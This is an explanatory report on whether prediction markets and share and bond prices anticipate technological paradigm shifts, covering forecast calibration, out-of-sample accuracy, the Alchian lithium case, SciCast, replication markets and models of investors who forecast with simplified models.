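# Do prediction markets anticipate paradigm shifts, and how well do market forecasts hold up out of sample?

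## What market forecasts, paradigm shifts and out-of-sample tests are

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Collins, in *Prediction markets*, traces the practice to bets on political events in the Italian city-states of the 16th century, and dates its modern era from the 1980s, when the University of Iowa set up the Iowa Electronic Markets for teaching and research. Ordinary financial markets also carry forecasts, though less directly. A share price depends on what buyers expect a company to pay out, and a bond yield depends partly on the inflation that lenders expect. Expert panels and websites such as Metaculus also produce combined probabilities, but these are crowd forecasts rather than prices because nobody trades on them.

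We can ask two questions about all of these instruments: whether they have anticipated technological breaks, and whether their accuracy on past cases holds up on new ones. Both questions depend on ideas that people easily confuse.

### How an event contract works

A contract might pay $1 if some event happens by 31 December and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract bought, while someone who puts it at 20% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract sold. The price moves until buyers want as many contracts as sellers offer.

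Why that price should be a probability is less obvious than it looks. The economist Charles Manski pressed the question in 2004, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with a model. Each trader has wealth y and a belief q about the chance of the event, takes the price p as given, and has no other stake in the outcome. Each also has logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Such a trader buys

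x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, and sells when the figure is negative. With $1,000, a belief of 40% and a price of 30 cents, that comes to about 476 contracts. A trader with the same wealth and a belief of 20% sells 476, so the market clears at 30 cents, the average of the two beliefs. This holds for any number of traders, because demand rises in a straight line with belief. When wealth differs, richer traders count for more: give the optimist $3,000 and the price settles at 35 cents.

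Manski had earlier found a much looser link between price and mean belief by assuming that traders stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At 33 cents, a buyer can take on twice as many contracts as a seller with the same money, so the market clears only with two sellers for every buyer, and the price marks the 67th percentile of beliefs instead of the mean. A price of 33 cents could therefore reflect a mean belief anywhere from 11% to 55%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as the worst case. When they simulated traders with more ordinary attitudes to risk, whose beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the mean belief. They also examined a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which stood at 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, while polls found that 62% of the public thought he was the likelier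 winner. The distributions of belief that fit both figures have means between 54% and 59%.

Reading a market price as a probability is a fair approximation, but it tends to be least accurate for technological breaks. The gap between the price and traders' mean belief is largest near $0 and $1 and grows as beliefs spread out, and a sudden break is usually a long shot on which people disagree. The mean belief can also differ from the truth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz connect the two by treating each belief as a noisy private signal, so that the errors cancel in the average, but this doesn't remove an error that all the traders share.

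### Share prices and bond yields

An event contract at least states what it is a forecast of. With shares and bonds, the reader has to supply a model first.

Bonds are the simpler case. In *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, the economist Fama (2018) writes the interest rate as the sum of an expected real return and expected inflation. A 4% yield could therefore reflect an expected real return of 2% and expected inflation of 2%, or an expected real return of 3% and expected inflation of 1%. To get an inflation forecast from the yield, Fama regresses later inflation on the interest rate, using past data to estimate the relationship between them. The forecast is useful as long as that relationship holds.

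*Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts* (Hong, Stein and Yu, 2007) models a share's price as next year's expected dividend multiplied by 1/(1 + r − ρ), where r is the rate at which investors discount the future and ρ is the fraction of the dividend that they expect to carry over from each year to the next. If ρ is 0.95, a share price of $20 fits an expected dividend of $2.00 with a discount rate of 5%, but it also fits $2.20 with 6%. The price alone is therefore not enough to distinguish better prospects from a change in the discount rate. Dividends are also an unreliable measure of a technology's success, because an invention may succeed completely while its benefits go to customers or a competitor.

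### Discontinuities and paradigm shifts

A technological discontinuity is a jump in a measured capability that would have taken many years at the earlier trend. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, measures the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new device takes it to 800. Those 200 units represent 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of more than 100 years large, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts ten robust cases of that size.

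The size of a discontinuity depends on the metric. A new cotton gin might greatly increase a machine's output in perfect laboratory conditions but have far less effect on the cotton ginned per worker per day. AI Impacts adds that even a metric like "cotton ginned per day by users" is incomplete until someone specifies where the figure will come from. An exchange must do nearly the same when it lists a contract. Once it has fixed the metric, threshold, date and source, a discontinuity is fairly easy to trade.

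A paradigm shift is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that scientists normally solve puzzles within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions. The paradigm supplies the puzzles and the standard for judging answers. When troublesome anomalies accumulate and scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, a revolution may replace it with a rival. In his view, there is no common measure for comparing the two.

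Hong and colleagues adapted the idea to finance and made it more tractable. In their model, two sources of public information, A and B, both drive a company's dividends, but each investor forecasts from only one at a time. An investor who uses A compares its forecast errors with those B would have produced, and the paradigm shift occurs when A has done badly enough that the investor switches to B. The investor never reaches the true model, which uses both sources. Unlike Kuhn's rival paradigms, the two models can be compared on a common measure, forecast error. A similar definition is useful for market forecasts. A paradigm shift is a change in the model that people use to understand a field, after which old trends and categories forecast badly.

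A paradigm shift is hard to write into a contract. The exchange must specify an event, a deadline and a resolution source (the body or document that decides whether the event happened) in advance, using the vocabulary of the day. In 1770, a contract on the coming revolution in chemistry would have had to be worded in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning bodies gave off. Lavoisier's chemistry did away with phlogiston. There is also no agreed date on which a paradigm shift occurs, and adherents of the old view may deny that one has. Collins observes more generally that outcomes of interest are often hard to write into a contract, which leaves traders with proxies. A benchmark used as a proxy for a paradigm shift can mislead them, because it may be beaten without any change in understanding or become irrelevant when understanding does change.

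### Efficiency, calibration, discrimination and early warning

People who say that a market "works" may mean any of four things.

Cochrane (2013) quotes Fama's 1970 definition of an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information. Competitive traders act on any known signal until nobody can expect abnormal profit from trading on it. Efficient prices can still turn out wrong, because they will not reflect a coming break that no one has information about. Efficiency is also hard to test. Interviewed by Walker in *Eugene Fama*, Fama insists that nobody can judge whether prices reflect all available information without first taking a stance on what the price should be. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the standard example, the capital asset pricing model, which ties a share's expected return only to its market risk.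 When returns depart from the model, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong, and the data alone cannot be used to determine which. Event contracts suffer less from this problem because each ends at $0 or $1, so a tester can compare prices with outcomes.

Calibration means that events happen about as often as their prices imply, so events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes discrimination as consistently giving higher probabilities to the outcomes that occur than to those that do not. Early warning also requires the price of the right contract to rise well above the event's usual rate while there is still time to act.

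Market forecasts can be well calibrated and score well on accuracy without anticipating which technological break will occur. If traders price each of twenty possible breaks at 5% and one occurs, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because one in twenty is 5%. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Nineteen contracts each contribute 0.05² = 0.0025 and the remaining one contributes 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 0.95, and dividing by twenty gives 0.0475. That score looks excellent, even though traders gave the break that occurred the same probability as the nineteen that did not.

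The reason becomes plain when the score is split into parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out the standard formula:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Siegert calls the first two reliability and resolution, but this report uses "discrimination" for the second to avoid confusion with the resolution of a contract. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. Here it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is the whole score. The score is low because breaks are rare, not because the traders were skilled. Two other sets of prices for the same twenty events make a useful comparison.

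| Prices | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on all twenty | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 0% on all twenty | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| 50% on the break that occurred and on one other, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.0250 |

Traders who gave every break a probability of zero would have scored 0.0500, only slightly worse than the calibrated traders. When events are rare, ruling them out is the most important mistake, but it barely worsens an average score. The prices in the bottom row are also perfectly calibrated, and only they would have helped anyone choose where to look for a break.

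The uniform 5% forecast was efficient if nobody could have known which break was coming. If a published result already pointed to one of the twenty, traders could have profited and the market was inefficient, even though its calibration and score would be the same in either case.

In any real version of this exercise, twenty cases would be too few to distinguish reliably between a 5% chance and a 10% chance. If each break had an independent 5% chance, exactly one would occur 38% of the time; if the true chance were 10%, double the price, exactly one would still occur 27% of the time. The 5% base rate also depends on which possible breaks are on the list. Merkle and Hartman make a related criticism of forecasting tournaments that mix wars, elections and share indices, where a base rate across all the questions has little meaning.

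The score also does not reflect when a forecast was made unless the scoring rule accounts for timing. The 50% in the table's bottom row could date from two years before the break or from the evening before. The tournament that Merkle and Hartman analyse, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, scored each day's forecast and averaged the scores over the life of each question. Forecasters who moved early towards the right answer did better under that rule, but the average does not show when they moved.

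### Two meanings of "out of sample"

In-sample accuracy is a forecasting rule's accuracy on the data used to fit or choose it, and out-of-sample accuracy is its accuracy on other data. Suppose an index of some capability reads 10, 13, 13 and 16 in four successive years. An analyst can fit a straight line, which misses the readings by 0.6 on average, or a cubic curve, which passes through all four exactly and so is more accurate in-sample. For year five, the line gives 17.5 and the curve gives 28, and the actual reading is 18. The line forecasts better because it captured the growth of roughly two points a year without fitting the noise in the four readings.

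In year six, someone invents a new method and the index jumps to 60, while the line gives 19.3. At two points a year, the 42-point rise is 21 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 20 years by the measure AI Impacts uses.

The analyst used neither reading to draw the line, so both years count as out of sample. Year five is new data from the same process, and it shows whether the analyst had found a pattern or only fitted noise. Year six comes after a regime change, which is a change in the process that generates the data. A rule can hold for any number of years like the fifth and still fail in the sixth. Revising the rule as data arrive helps only after the change has happened. AI Impacts' researchers, for example, adopt a faster trend only once they have seen two jumps in a row.

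Traders set a price before the outcome, so every market forecast is out of sample in a trivial sense. But people use past data to fit claims about what prices mean, for instance that long-shot prices on a given exchange should be marked down by a certain amount, or that a given yield implies a given rate of growth. Those claims can fail in either way.

Whether markets anticipate paradigm shifts depends on how they perform across a regime change. Thousands of settled contracts on elections and football matches can show that prices will be well calibrated for more events of the same kind, but they do not answer that question. The failure of the straight line does not show that markets would fail too, because a trader can read about the new method in the week it appears, or may work in the laboratory that is building it.

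There are three main views on whether prediction markets anticipate paradigm shifts. The optimistic view is that markets in technology absorb new information quickly and mostly have lower errors than professional forecasters and polls, as Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2012) report of prediction markets in general in *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting*. A second view, close to that of Hong and colleagues, is that traders cannot price what their models leave out until the errors have accumulated. The third is that traders may well see the change coming, but the available contracts give them no good way to bet on it. The three views differ on whether accuracy on familiar events carries over to unfamiliar ones, whether prices have moved before or after breakthroughs, and whether a flat price means that traders doubt the change or only that they have no trade worth making.

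## The view that markets detect technological change early

The case for early detection goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread among many people, and that prices let them act on what others know without anyone having to collect it all in one place. For example, an engineer may know that a prototype works, while a supplier may know that orders for a certain material have doubled. If both trade, the price will reflect what they know, even if they never meet.

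Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed deliberately creating market prices for scientific claims. He thought academic institutions reward people for being popular rather than right, and he wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions in a market he called "idea futures". A bank would sell a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if a claim proves true and the other worth $10 if it proves false. Someone who believes the claim keeps the "true" coupon and sells the other. Judges rule on an agreed date, and until then the price of the "true" coupon serves as the current consensus. Anyone who wants an answer can also subsidise a market-maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. The subsidy goes to the traders who moved the price towards the eventual verdict.

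One of Hanson's examples is continental drift, a real paradigm shift. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915, his contemporaries called it impossible, and geologists began to take it seriously only in the 1960s. With idea futures, Wegener could have opened a market that a panel of geologists would judge a century later and offered to bet at odds of 1 to 4, thereby claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His critics would have had to accept that figure or bet money to lower it.

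The example also eases the problem of wording a contract on a coming revolution, because once somebody has proposed the new theory, the contract can use its terms. But Hanson acknowledged that past questions may have relied on concepts that no longer make sense, and he called for historical studies of how often old controversies get resolved.

### How one informed trader moves a price

Hanson explains the mechanism with an imaginary laboratory. A science foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a subatomic particle, so it subsidises a market on whether the mass is above a certain value instead of choosing researchers to fund. The laboratory sees a price of about 5% and estimates that it can settle the question for $300,000, with two researchers working for three years. When the experiment is finished, the price is 4%, but the result implies a chance of at most 0.1%. The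 laboratory keeps the result secret while it bets against a high mass, and its trades push the price down to 2.5%. It then publishes, and over the next few months most people accept the experiment. The price falls to 0.7%, and the laboratory sells its bets for a gain of $400,000.

The laboratory's trades cause only part of the fall in price, and the rest has to come from other people changing their minds. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If everyone else still puts the probability at 4%, a trader who puts it at 0.1% needs about 38% of all the money in the market to bring the price down to 2.5%.

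The bet is also unattractive. The laboratory pays about 97 cents for each $1 contract and sells at about 99 cents, so to gain $400,000 it must buy around 16 million contracts for $15 million. Someone who knows that a breakthrough *will* happen needs far less money. If the price starts at 4 cents and the insider pays 10 cents on average while driving it up, the same gain takes about 444,000 contracts and $44,000. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect early warning from markets, because private knowledge of a breakthrough is worth most when everyone else thinks the breakthrough is unlikely.

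Other traders don't need to see the insider's evidence, because they can learn from the order itself. Suppose a contract on some breakthrough trades at 4 cents and a large order to buy arrives. Suppose also that half of all large orders come from people who know the outcome, while the other half are purchases or sales at random. If the breakthrough is coming, 75% of large orders will be purchases. If it isn't, only 25% will be. By Bayes' rule, which gives the size of the update that a piece of evidence justifies, the probability after one purchase is

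0.04 × 0.75 / (0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.25) = 11%

and a second purchase by a different trader takes it to 27%. Two orders have raised the price nearly sevenfold although nobody has published anything. But the result depends heavily on how many informed traders people believe there are. If only one large order in ten comes from someone who knows, the first purchase raises the probability from 4% to just 4.8%.

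Hanson addresses the worry that somebody could fake the signal with the example of a food company that considers betting down the odds that peanut butter is deadly, to hide the evidence. He argues that the company would have to keep spending without limit, and that its own employees, knowing it was bluffing, could bet against it anonymously. He also argues that a market should do at least as well as any poll or expert committee that exists alongside it. If the committee were reliably better, traders could make easy money by copying it, and the price would move to the committee's figure.

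### The lithium in the hydrogen bomb

The most famous example of this kind of inference involves share prices rather than event contracts. In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. Economists there knew the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb, but the physicists wouldn't tell them which metal it depended on. Alchian looked up the producers of each candidate in a government yearbook, followed their share prices, and saw one rise much faster than the others. He circulated a memorandum that named lithium. RAND told him to withdraw it, and no copy survives.

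In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) reconstructed Alchian's study from share prices in the *Wall Street Journal*. He compared Lithium Corporation of America with producers of the three other metals that Alchian remembered considering. The key date is 1 March 1954, when the United States tested its first lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands.

| Share or index | Two months before the test (31 December to 26 February) | Rest of 1954 (26 February to 30 December) |
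|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | +73% | +224% |
| Beryllium Corporation | +10% | +49% |
| American Smelting (thallium) | +2% | +57% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +84% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +5% | +36% |

The gap before the test is striking, and later demand for the metal gave some support to the rise. Lithium Corporation's sales doubled in 1955 and nearly doubled again in 1956, and by 1961 more than half of lithium production was going to the US Atomic Energy Commission. (The profits were less impressive: the company earned less in 1955 than in 1954.)

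Newhard's data don't fit Alchian's own account very well, though. Alchian recalled that the share rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and that he wrote his memorandum in January, before the test. In the data, the share ended 1953 at $5.125, slightly below where it had started the year, and reached $13 only on 23 March, three weeks after the test. If Alchian did write in January, the rise he had seen by then was much smaller than the one he remembered.

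Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether that smaller move was unusual. He took the share's average return from January to July 1953 as normal and added up the differences between actual and normal returns from August onwards. The total became statistically significant in mid-November and mostly stayed so until mid-December, which supports Alchian. But when Struby ended the baseline period one month earlier, the result was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. When he added April to December 1954 to the baseline, the returns were generally insignificant until the end of March 1954, after news of the test.

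The longer baseline is a problem because the share had begun to respond differently to the market. In early 1953 a 1% move in the Dow went with a move of about 0.4% in Lithium Corporation's share, and after the test it went with one of about 1.4%. This is a small-scale example of the problem of regime change, since measuring an abnormal return requires assuming that "normal" has stayed the same.

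The early rise also has other possible explanations. On 30 November 1953 the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year before, and Struby thinks informed traders could conceivably have bought ahead of that report. The press was also linking lithium to hydrogen bombs. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that the bombs might use it. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called the metal the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named its three producers, including Lithium Corporation. From that day a reader of the *Journal* could have reached Alchian's conclusion without looking at share prices.

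Newhard still sees the case as an example of Hayek's argument, with private information spreading gradually into the price, which seems reasonable. However, people in the weapons programme already knew what the price revealed. Alchian also knew that there was a bomb and had a short list of candidate metals. The share price helped him choose among them, but it would have meant little to someone who wasn't already trying to identify the metal.

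### Markets built for science and technology

Event markets let people bet directly on technological change, and several people have tried Hanson's idea. On the Foresight Exchange website, users trade claims about science, technology and other events for play money. Sampathkumar (2006), in *Technological Forecasting by Artificial Asset Markets*, reviews it alongside other experimental markets and measures how well such markets forecast technology. He finds that, on average, market prices implied a probability above 75% for the eventual outcome from about two years before the question closed. Those two years were 59% of a market's life, so the markets ran for a little over three years on average.

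Two years is useful warning, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the advances happened. If most of them missed their deadlines, traders could have done well by pricing every claim low, as in the earlier example of twenty breaks priced at 5%. The average shows early detection only if it also holds for the advances that did happen.

SciCast was a much larger attempt. Robin Hanson, Kathryn Laskey and Charles Twardy founded it at George Mason University with money from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Forecasting Tomorrow's Technology Today*. Participants traded for points. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) explains that large changes to a forecast required more points but earned more if they proved right, so better forecasters accumulated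 points and gained more influence over the forecasts. Participants could also link questions. If they had linked cherry production to honeybee numbers, a higher forecast of honeybee losses would automatically lower the forecast for cherries. Such links are attractive for forecasting technology because news about one component should change the forecast for everything that depends on it.

IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports more than 10,000 participants and more than 700 questions, and states that an independent evaluation found SciCast more accurate than current benchmarks by "up to 40%". The document is the funder's own publicity sheet and doesn't name the benchmarks, and "up to" describes the most favourable comparison rather than the typical one. The sample questions are also modest, such as whether a US military research project will enter its third phase by June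 2015 and what the consumer version of Google Glass will cost when it goes on sale. These test whether a crowd can follow projects already under way, which is valuable to a funder but falls short of anticipating a paradigm shift.

### Replications and company earnings

Hanson's proposal has come closest to its original purpose in markets on whether published findings will replicate. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), the first of these began after the economist Anna Dreber was talking in a bar about a psychology study she thought "cute, but unlikely to be true", and a friend pointed her to Hanson's paper. She and her colleagues then set up a market on which psychology papers would fail to replicate.

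Camerer and colleagues followed in 2018 with 21 social-science studies that *Nature* and *Science* had published between 2010 and 2015. They opened the market before running the replications, so the test was properly out of sample. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports that the traders did a very good job of predicting which studies would hold up. (The blog's author is a colleague of Hanson's and an admirer of the idea.)

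Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects to the whole approach because running an experiment is the only real way to learn whether a hypothesis is true, and few people betting in such a market will have run one, so they contribute opinions rather than information. Hanson's example of a neutrino laboratory is meant to answer this objection, since the expected profit would fund the experiment. But that requires a market large enough to support positions in the millions, and traders in the replication markets were not financing laboratories.

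I think a better answer is available for replication markets in particular.

The original paper already contains a good deal of evidence, such as the sample size and the plausibility of the claim, so a trader who reads it carefully can contribute more than opinion. This also limits what the results can show, because these traders were judging findings that researchers had already written up. Traders did worse with new experiments. In a market on hypotheses from a social-science programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, neither the prices nor a survey predicted the outcomes well.

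The newest evidence concerns company earnings. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, studied 299 contracts that traded between September and November 2025 on Polymarket, which together with Kalshi handles most prediction-market trading. Each contract paid $1 if a company's earnings per share beat the analyst consensus recorded when the contract opened. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast that the company would do so, traders were right 68% of the time a week before the announcement and 77% the day before. Analysts who issued forecasts while the contracts were trading were right 62% of the time.

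Much of the traders' advantage over analysts may come from allowing for a well-known bias in analysts' forecasts. Because 74% of the companies beat the consensus, someone who always forecast a beat would have been right more often than the traders were a week ahead, and wrong on only about nine more contracts than the traders were on the last day. This rule didn't require hindsight, since the share of companies that beat the consensus has climbed from about 45% in 1983 to roughly 75%. A common explanation is that analysts lower their forecasts to please the managers they cover.

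A different test in the same paper is more favourable to the market. Gómez-Cram and colleagues used earnings surprises to explain how share prices moved when earnings were announced. Surprises relative to the analysts' forecasts explained 3.6% of the variation, surprises relative to the contract prices explained 4.0%, and the two together explained 5.8%. The contract prices must have contained some information that the analysts' forecasts lacked. They also tended to move before the analysts revised their figures. This is good evidence for Hayek's argument, particularly as the average contract attracted only about $23,000 of trading. However, the contracts typically opened about a week before the announcement, when the quarter was over and the company's accountants already knew most of the result.

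### Insiders and precursors

In the lithium, replication and earnings cases, traders inferred what other people already knew or what existing evidence already suggested, so these cases don't show foresight of something nobody yet knew. Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that such foresight is seldom necessary, because breakthroughs usually have insiders and precursors. Somebody runs the first successful experiment and somebody else orders the materials months or years before the public hears of it.

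The history of the lithium bomb fits this reply well. The physicist Edward Teller set out the advantages of lithium fuel in a memo of June 1951, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed that month to start producing it. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory was preparing a test by August 1953. The share price began to rise in November 1953, about four months before the test. By then, people inside the programme had known for more than two years that lithium was a serious candidate. The delay was even longer for Wegener's theory, since published evidence was available for decades before most geologists accepted it.

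If the reply is right, how much warning a market can give depends on how long insiders have known and whether they can trade. Both vary a great deal. The developers of an AI system that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad may learn of it only days before everyone else. Newhard points out that in 1954 insiders could still trade legally on what they knew, and that a US federal court ruled against the practice only in 1966. A similar secret today might take longer to affect a share price.

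Insiders can also be wrong. In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. They had run the experiment themselves and believed the result. If a market had existed, they would have had good reason to buy, and traders who took their orders as a sign of knowledge would have raised the price of a breakthrough that never came. Hanson responds that specialist traders would have corrected the price. Perhaps they would have, but for each precursor that leads to a breakthrough, traders have to reject others that look much the same.

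Sometimes a share price rises before a discovery that no insider knew about. The designers of Castle Bravo expected a yield of about five or six megatons and got fifteen, because the physicists who had measured lithium's behaviour had missed an important reaction in lithium-7, the isotope that made up most of the fuel's lithium. The result made the rival liquid-fuelled design obsolete, and the programme cancelled that design's test. Lithium Corporation's share price had risen 73% in the two months before the explosion, but no buyer could have known about the missing reaction.

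## The view that markets miss changes outside the models traders use

The case for early detection depends on somebody trading on private knowledge. The sceptical view is that prices can fail to reflect even information everyone has, if traders forecast with a model that leaves it out.

### Forecasting with one variable at a time

Hong and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can use all the available information. General Motors' annual filing for 2004, for example, ran to more than 100 pages. Investors pick out the few figures that are important under their theory, and psychological research suggests that they then treat the theory as if it were the whole truth.

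In their model, the two sources of public information, A and B, combine with chance to set each quarter's dividend:

dividend = A + B + noise

An investor who values the share from A alone decides when to switch by tracking p, the probability that A is the right model rather than B. Each new dividend multiplies the odds on A, which are p/(1 − p), by

L = exp(−[(error of A)² − (error of B)²] / 2v)

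where v is the variance of the noise. The investor goes on using A until p falls below a threshold, which is 5% in the main simulations, and then uses B alone until B fails by the same standard. The investor never reaches the true model because it has a probability of zero from the start.

Suppose a company normally pays a dividend of 45 cents a quarter and its share is normally worth $30. Strong sales (A) raise the dividend by 10 cents, and the progress of a rival technology (B) lowers it by 20 cents. Both effects stay the same for a year. Random noise in the dividend has a standard deviation of 10 cents but happens to be zero every quarter, so the company pays 35 cents each time. Model A, which uses only sales, forecasts 55 cents and misses by 20. Model B, which uses only the rival's progress, would have forecast 25 cents and missed by 10. The likelihood ratio of A to B, L, is therefore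 exp(−300/200), or 0.22. An investor who starts out 90% sure of model A will be 67% sure after one quarter, then 31%, 9% and 2% sure after the next three.

After the second quarter, B is more than twice as likely as A by the investor's own figures, but the share price hasn't moved. It falls only after the fourth quarter, from $32.22 to $25.56, if the news fades as slowly as in the paper's simulations. The new price is also wrong, because an investor who used both kinds of news would pay $27.78, while this one has stopped using the good news about sales in order to use the bad news about the rival.

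Part of the delay comes from the threshold for rejecting a model. In a 2003 version of the paper, Hong and colleagues justify it with the psychological finding that people resist giving up their theories, and they allow for investors who reject a model only when it is almost certainly wrong. The main predictions barely change if investors have different thresholds, so that they switch one after another and the price slides instead of jumping.

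The speed of learning is also proportional to (A − B)², the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Halving the gap makes learning four times slower, and if the forecasts are identical, no dividend can distinguish the models. This makes a technological break hard to detect early. When a faster trend has just begun, it implies nearly the same reading for next quarter as the old trend does, so the first few readings contain very little evidence of the change.

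### Predictions and tests

The model predicts some familiar patterns in share returns. Shares that have recently done well keep doing well for a while because investors repeat the same mistake, and expensive shares later do worse than cheap ones. More distinctively, it predicts that expensive shares with a run of disappointing news will have lower returns than their price and their news would separately imply. The disappointments suggest that the two models' forecasts differ, which makes a switch more likely. Returns on these shares should also be more volatile and negatively skewed, meaning that the extreme moves are mostly falls. Cheap shares with a run of good news should have higher returns, more volatility and positive skewness.

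Hong and colleagues simulated 2,500 shares over 25 years, then ran matching regressions on actual shares from 1971 to 2004. They measured news by how each share moved in the three days around its earnings announcements. The table gives the effect of belonging to each group beyond the separate effects of price and news. Returns and volatility are in percentage points a year. "Halves" means the researchers divided shares at the median, and "thirds" means they compared the top and bottom thirds.

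| Group and measure | Simulated, halves | Actual, halves | Simulated, thirds | Actual, thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, good news: return | +7.1 | +2.1 | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Expensive, bad news: return | −8.8 | −2.6 | −3.8 | −2.4 |
| Cheap, good news: volatility | +5.2 | −1.2 | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| Expensive, bad news: volatility | +5.3 | −0.7 | +9.1 | +4.2 |
| Cheap, good news: skewness | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
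| Expensive, bad news: skewness | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The returns support the theory, although the effects are smaller than in the simulations. Volatility fits the theory only when the groups are more extreme. The skewness result, in the bottom row, is the weakest. Expensive shares generally have more negative skewness, but a run of bad news does not make it more negative. This matters because a sudden collapse after bad news is the pattern that most resembles investors abandoning an old paradigm.

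When Hong and colleagues changed the simulation so that one of the two simple models was true, none of the return patterns appeared. This suggests that returns are predictable in this way only when the truth lies outside the models investors consider, and not merely because investors are still learning. The result isn't conclusive, because the economists Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel have shown that rational investors who must learn which of many variables matter can also leave returns that look predictable in past data. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that investors in their simulations learn about each share separately, whereas a new technology would probably change how investors value a whole industry at once.

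Their example of a paradigm shift is Amazon. From its flotation in May 1997 until its share price peaked in December 1999, analysts stressed its revenue growth and dismissed its gross margins, which were much lower than those of the bookshop chain Barnes & Noble. Several argued that comparing the two companies was a mistake. After disappointing Christmas sales in 1999, many analysts began to treat Amazon as an ordinary retailer, and some justified downgrades with margin figures that had long been public.

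The case shows old information acquiring a new meaning, but it doesn't show that the analysts had moved closer to the truth. The view of Amazon as another Barnes & Noble gave little indication that it would become one of the largest companies in the world. A rise and fall in a share price doesn't prove that investors were using the wrong model either. In a model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, fully rational investors produce the same rise and fall in technology shares.

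### Simple models and distant forecasts

*Model Complexity, Expectations, and Asset Prices* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Vedolin, 2023) studies investors who can fit any linear statistical model to past data, provided it has no more than a certain number of factors, which are hidden influences that evolve over time. The investors update by Bayes' rule and have a very long history to learn from. If their limit is at least the true number of factors, they learn to forecast well. If it is lower, they become certain of whichever model within the limit comes closest to the truth. More data cannot correct this mistake, because they gave every more complex model a probability of zero.

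The error from using a model with too few factors may not show up in short-term forecasts. Suppose that growth in some capability is 10 points above normal this year, and that such variation comes equally from new methods, whose effect fades by 5% a year, and bursts of spending, whose effect fades by 80% a year. A trader whose model has only one factor will settle on a single rate between the two. Under a formula in an earlier draft by Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Vedolin (2021), the trader will expect any excess growth to be 57.5% as large each year as it was the year before.

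The trader's forecast for next year is right on average, since 5.75 of the 10 points will remain. Four years ahead, the trader expects 1.1 points to remain, but the true average is 4.1. Ten years ahead, the trader expects almost none to remain, but the true average is 3.0. Someone using this model could do respectably on one-year contracts for a long time while badly mispricing ten-year ones. A good record at short horizons is therefore weak evidence that distant forecasts are accurate, even if the process generating the data never changes.

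Molavi and colleagues find support for their theory in currency markets. If investors forecast well, a currency with a high interest rate should on average lose enough value to cancel the extra interest. In fact, high-interest currencies earn more than they should over periods of a week to a quarter, and less over longer periods. Investors who used a one-factor model of interest rates would produce both errors. Molavi and colleagues derived this pattern from interest rates alone, without exchange-rate data, which makes the match harder to dismiss as overfitting. The errors in surveys of professional forecasters also follow the one-factor pattern fairly closely. Professionals may well use better models than amateurs, but *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, a 2025 critique of standard macroeconomic theory, points out that even the most sophisticated financial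 firms simplify when they forecast prices.

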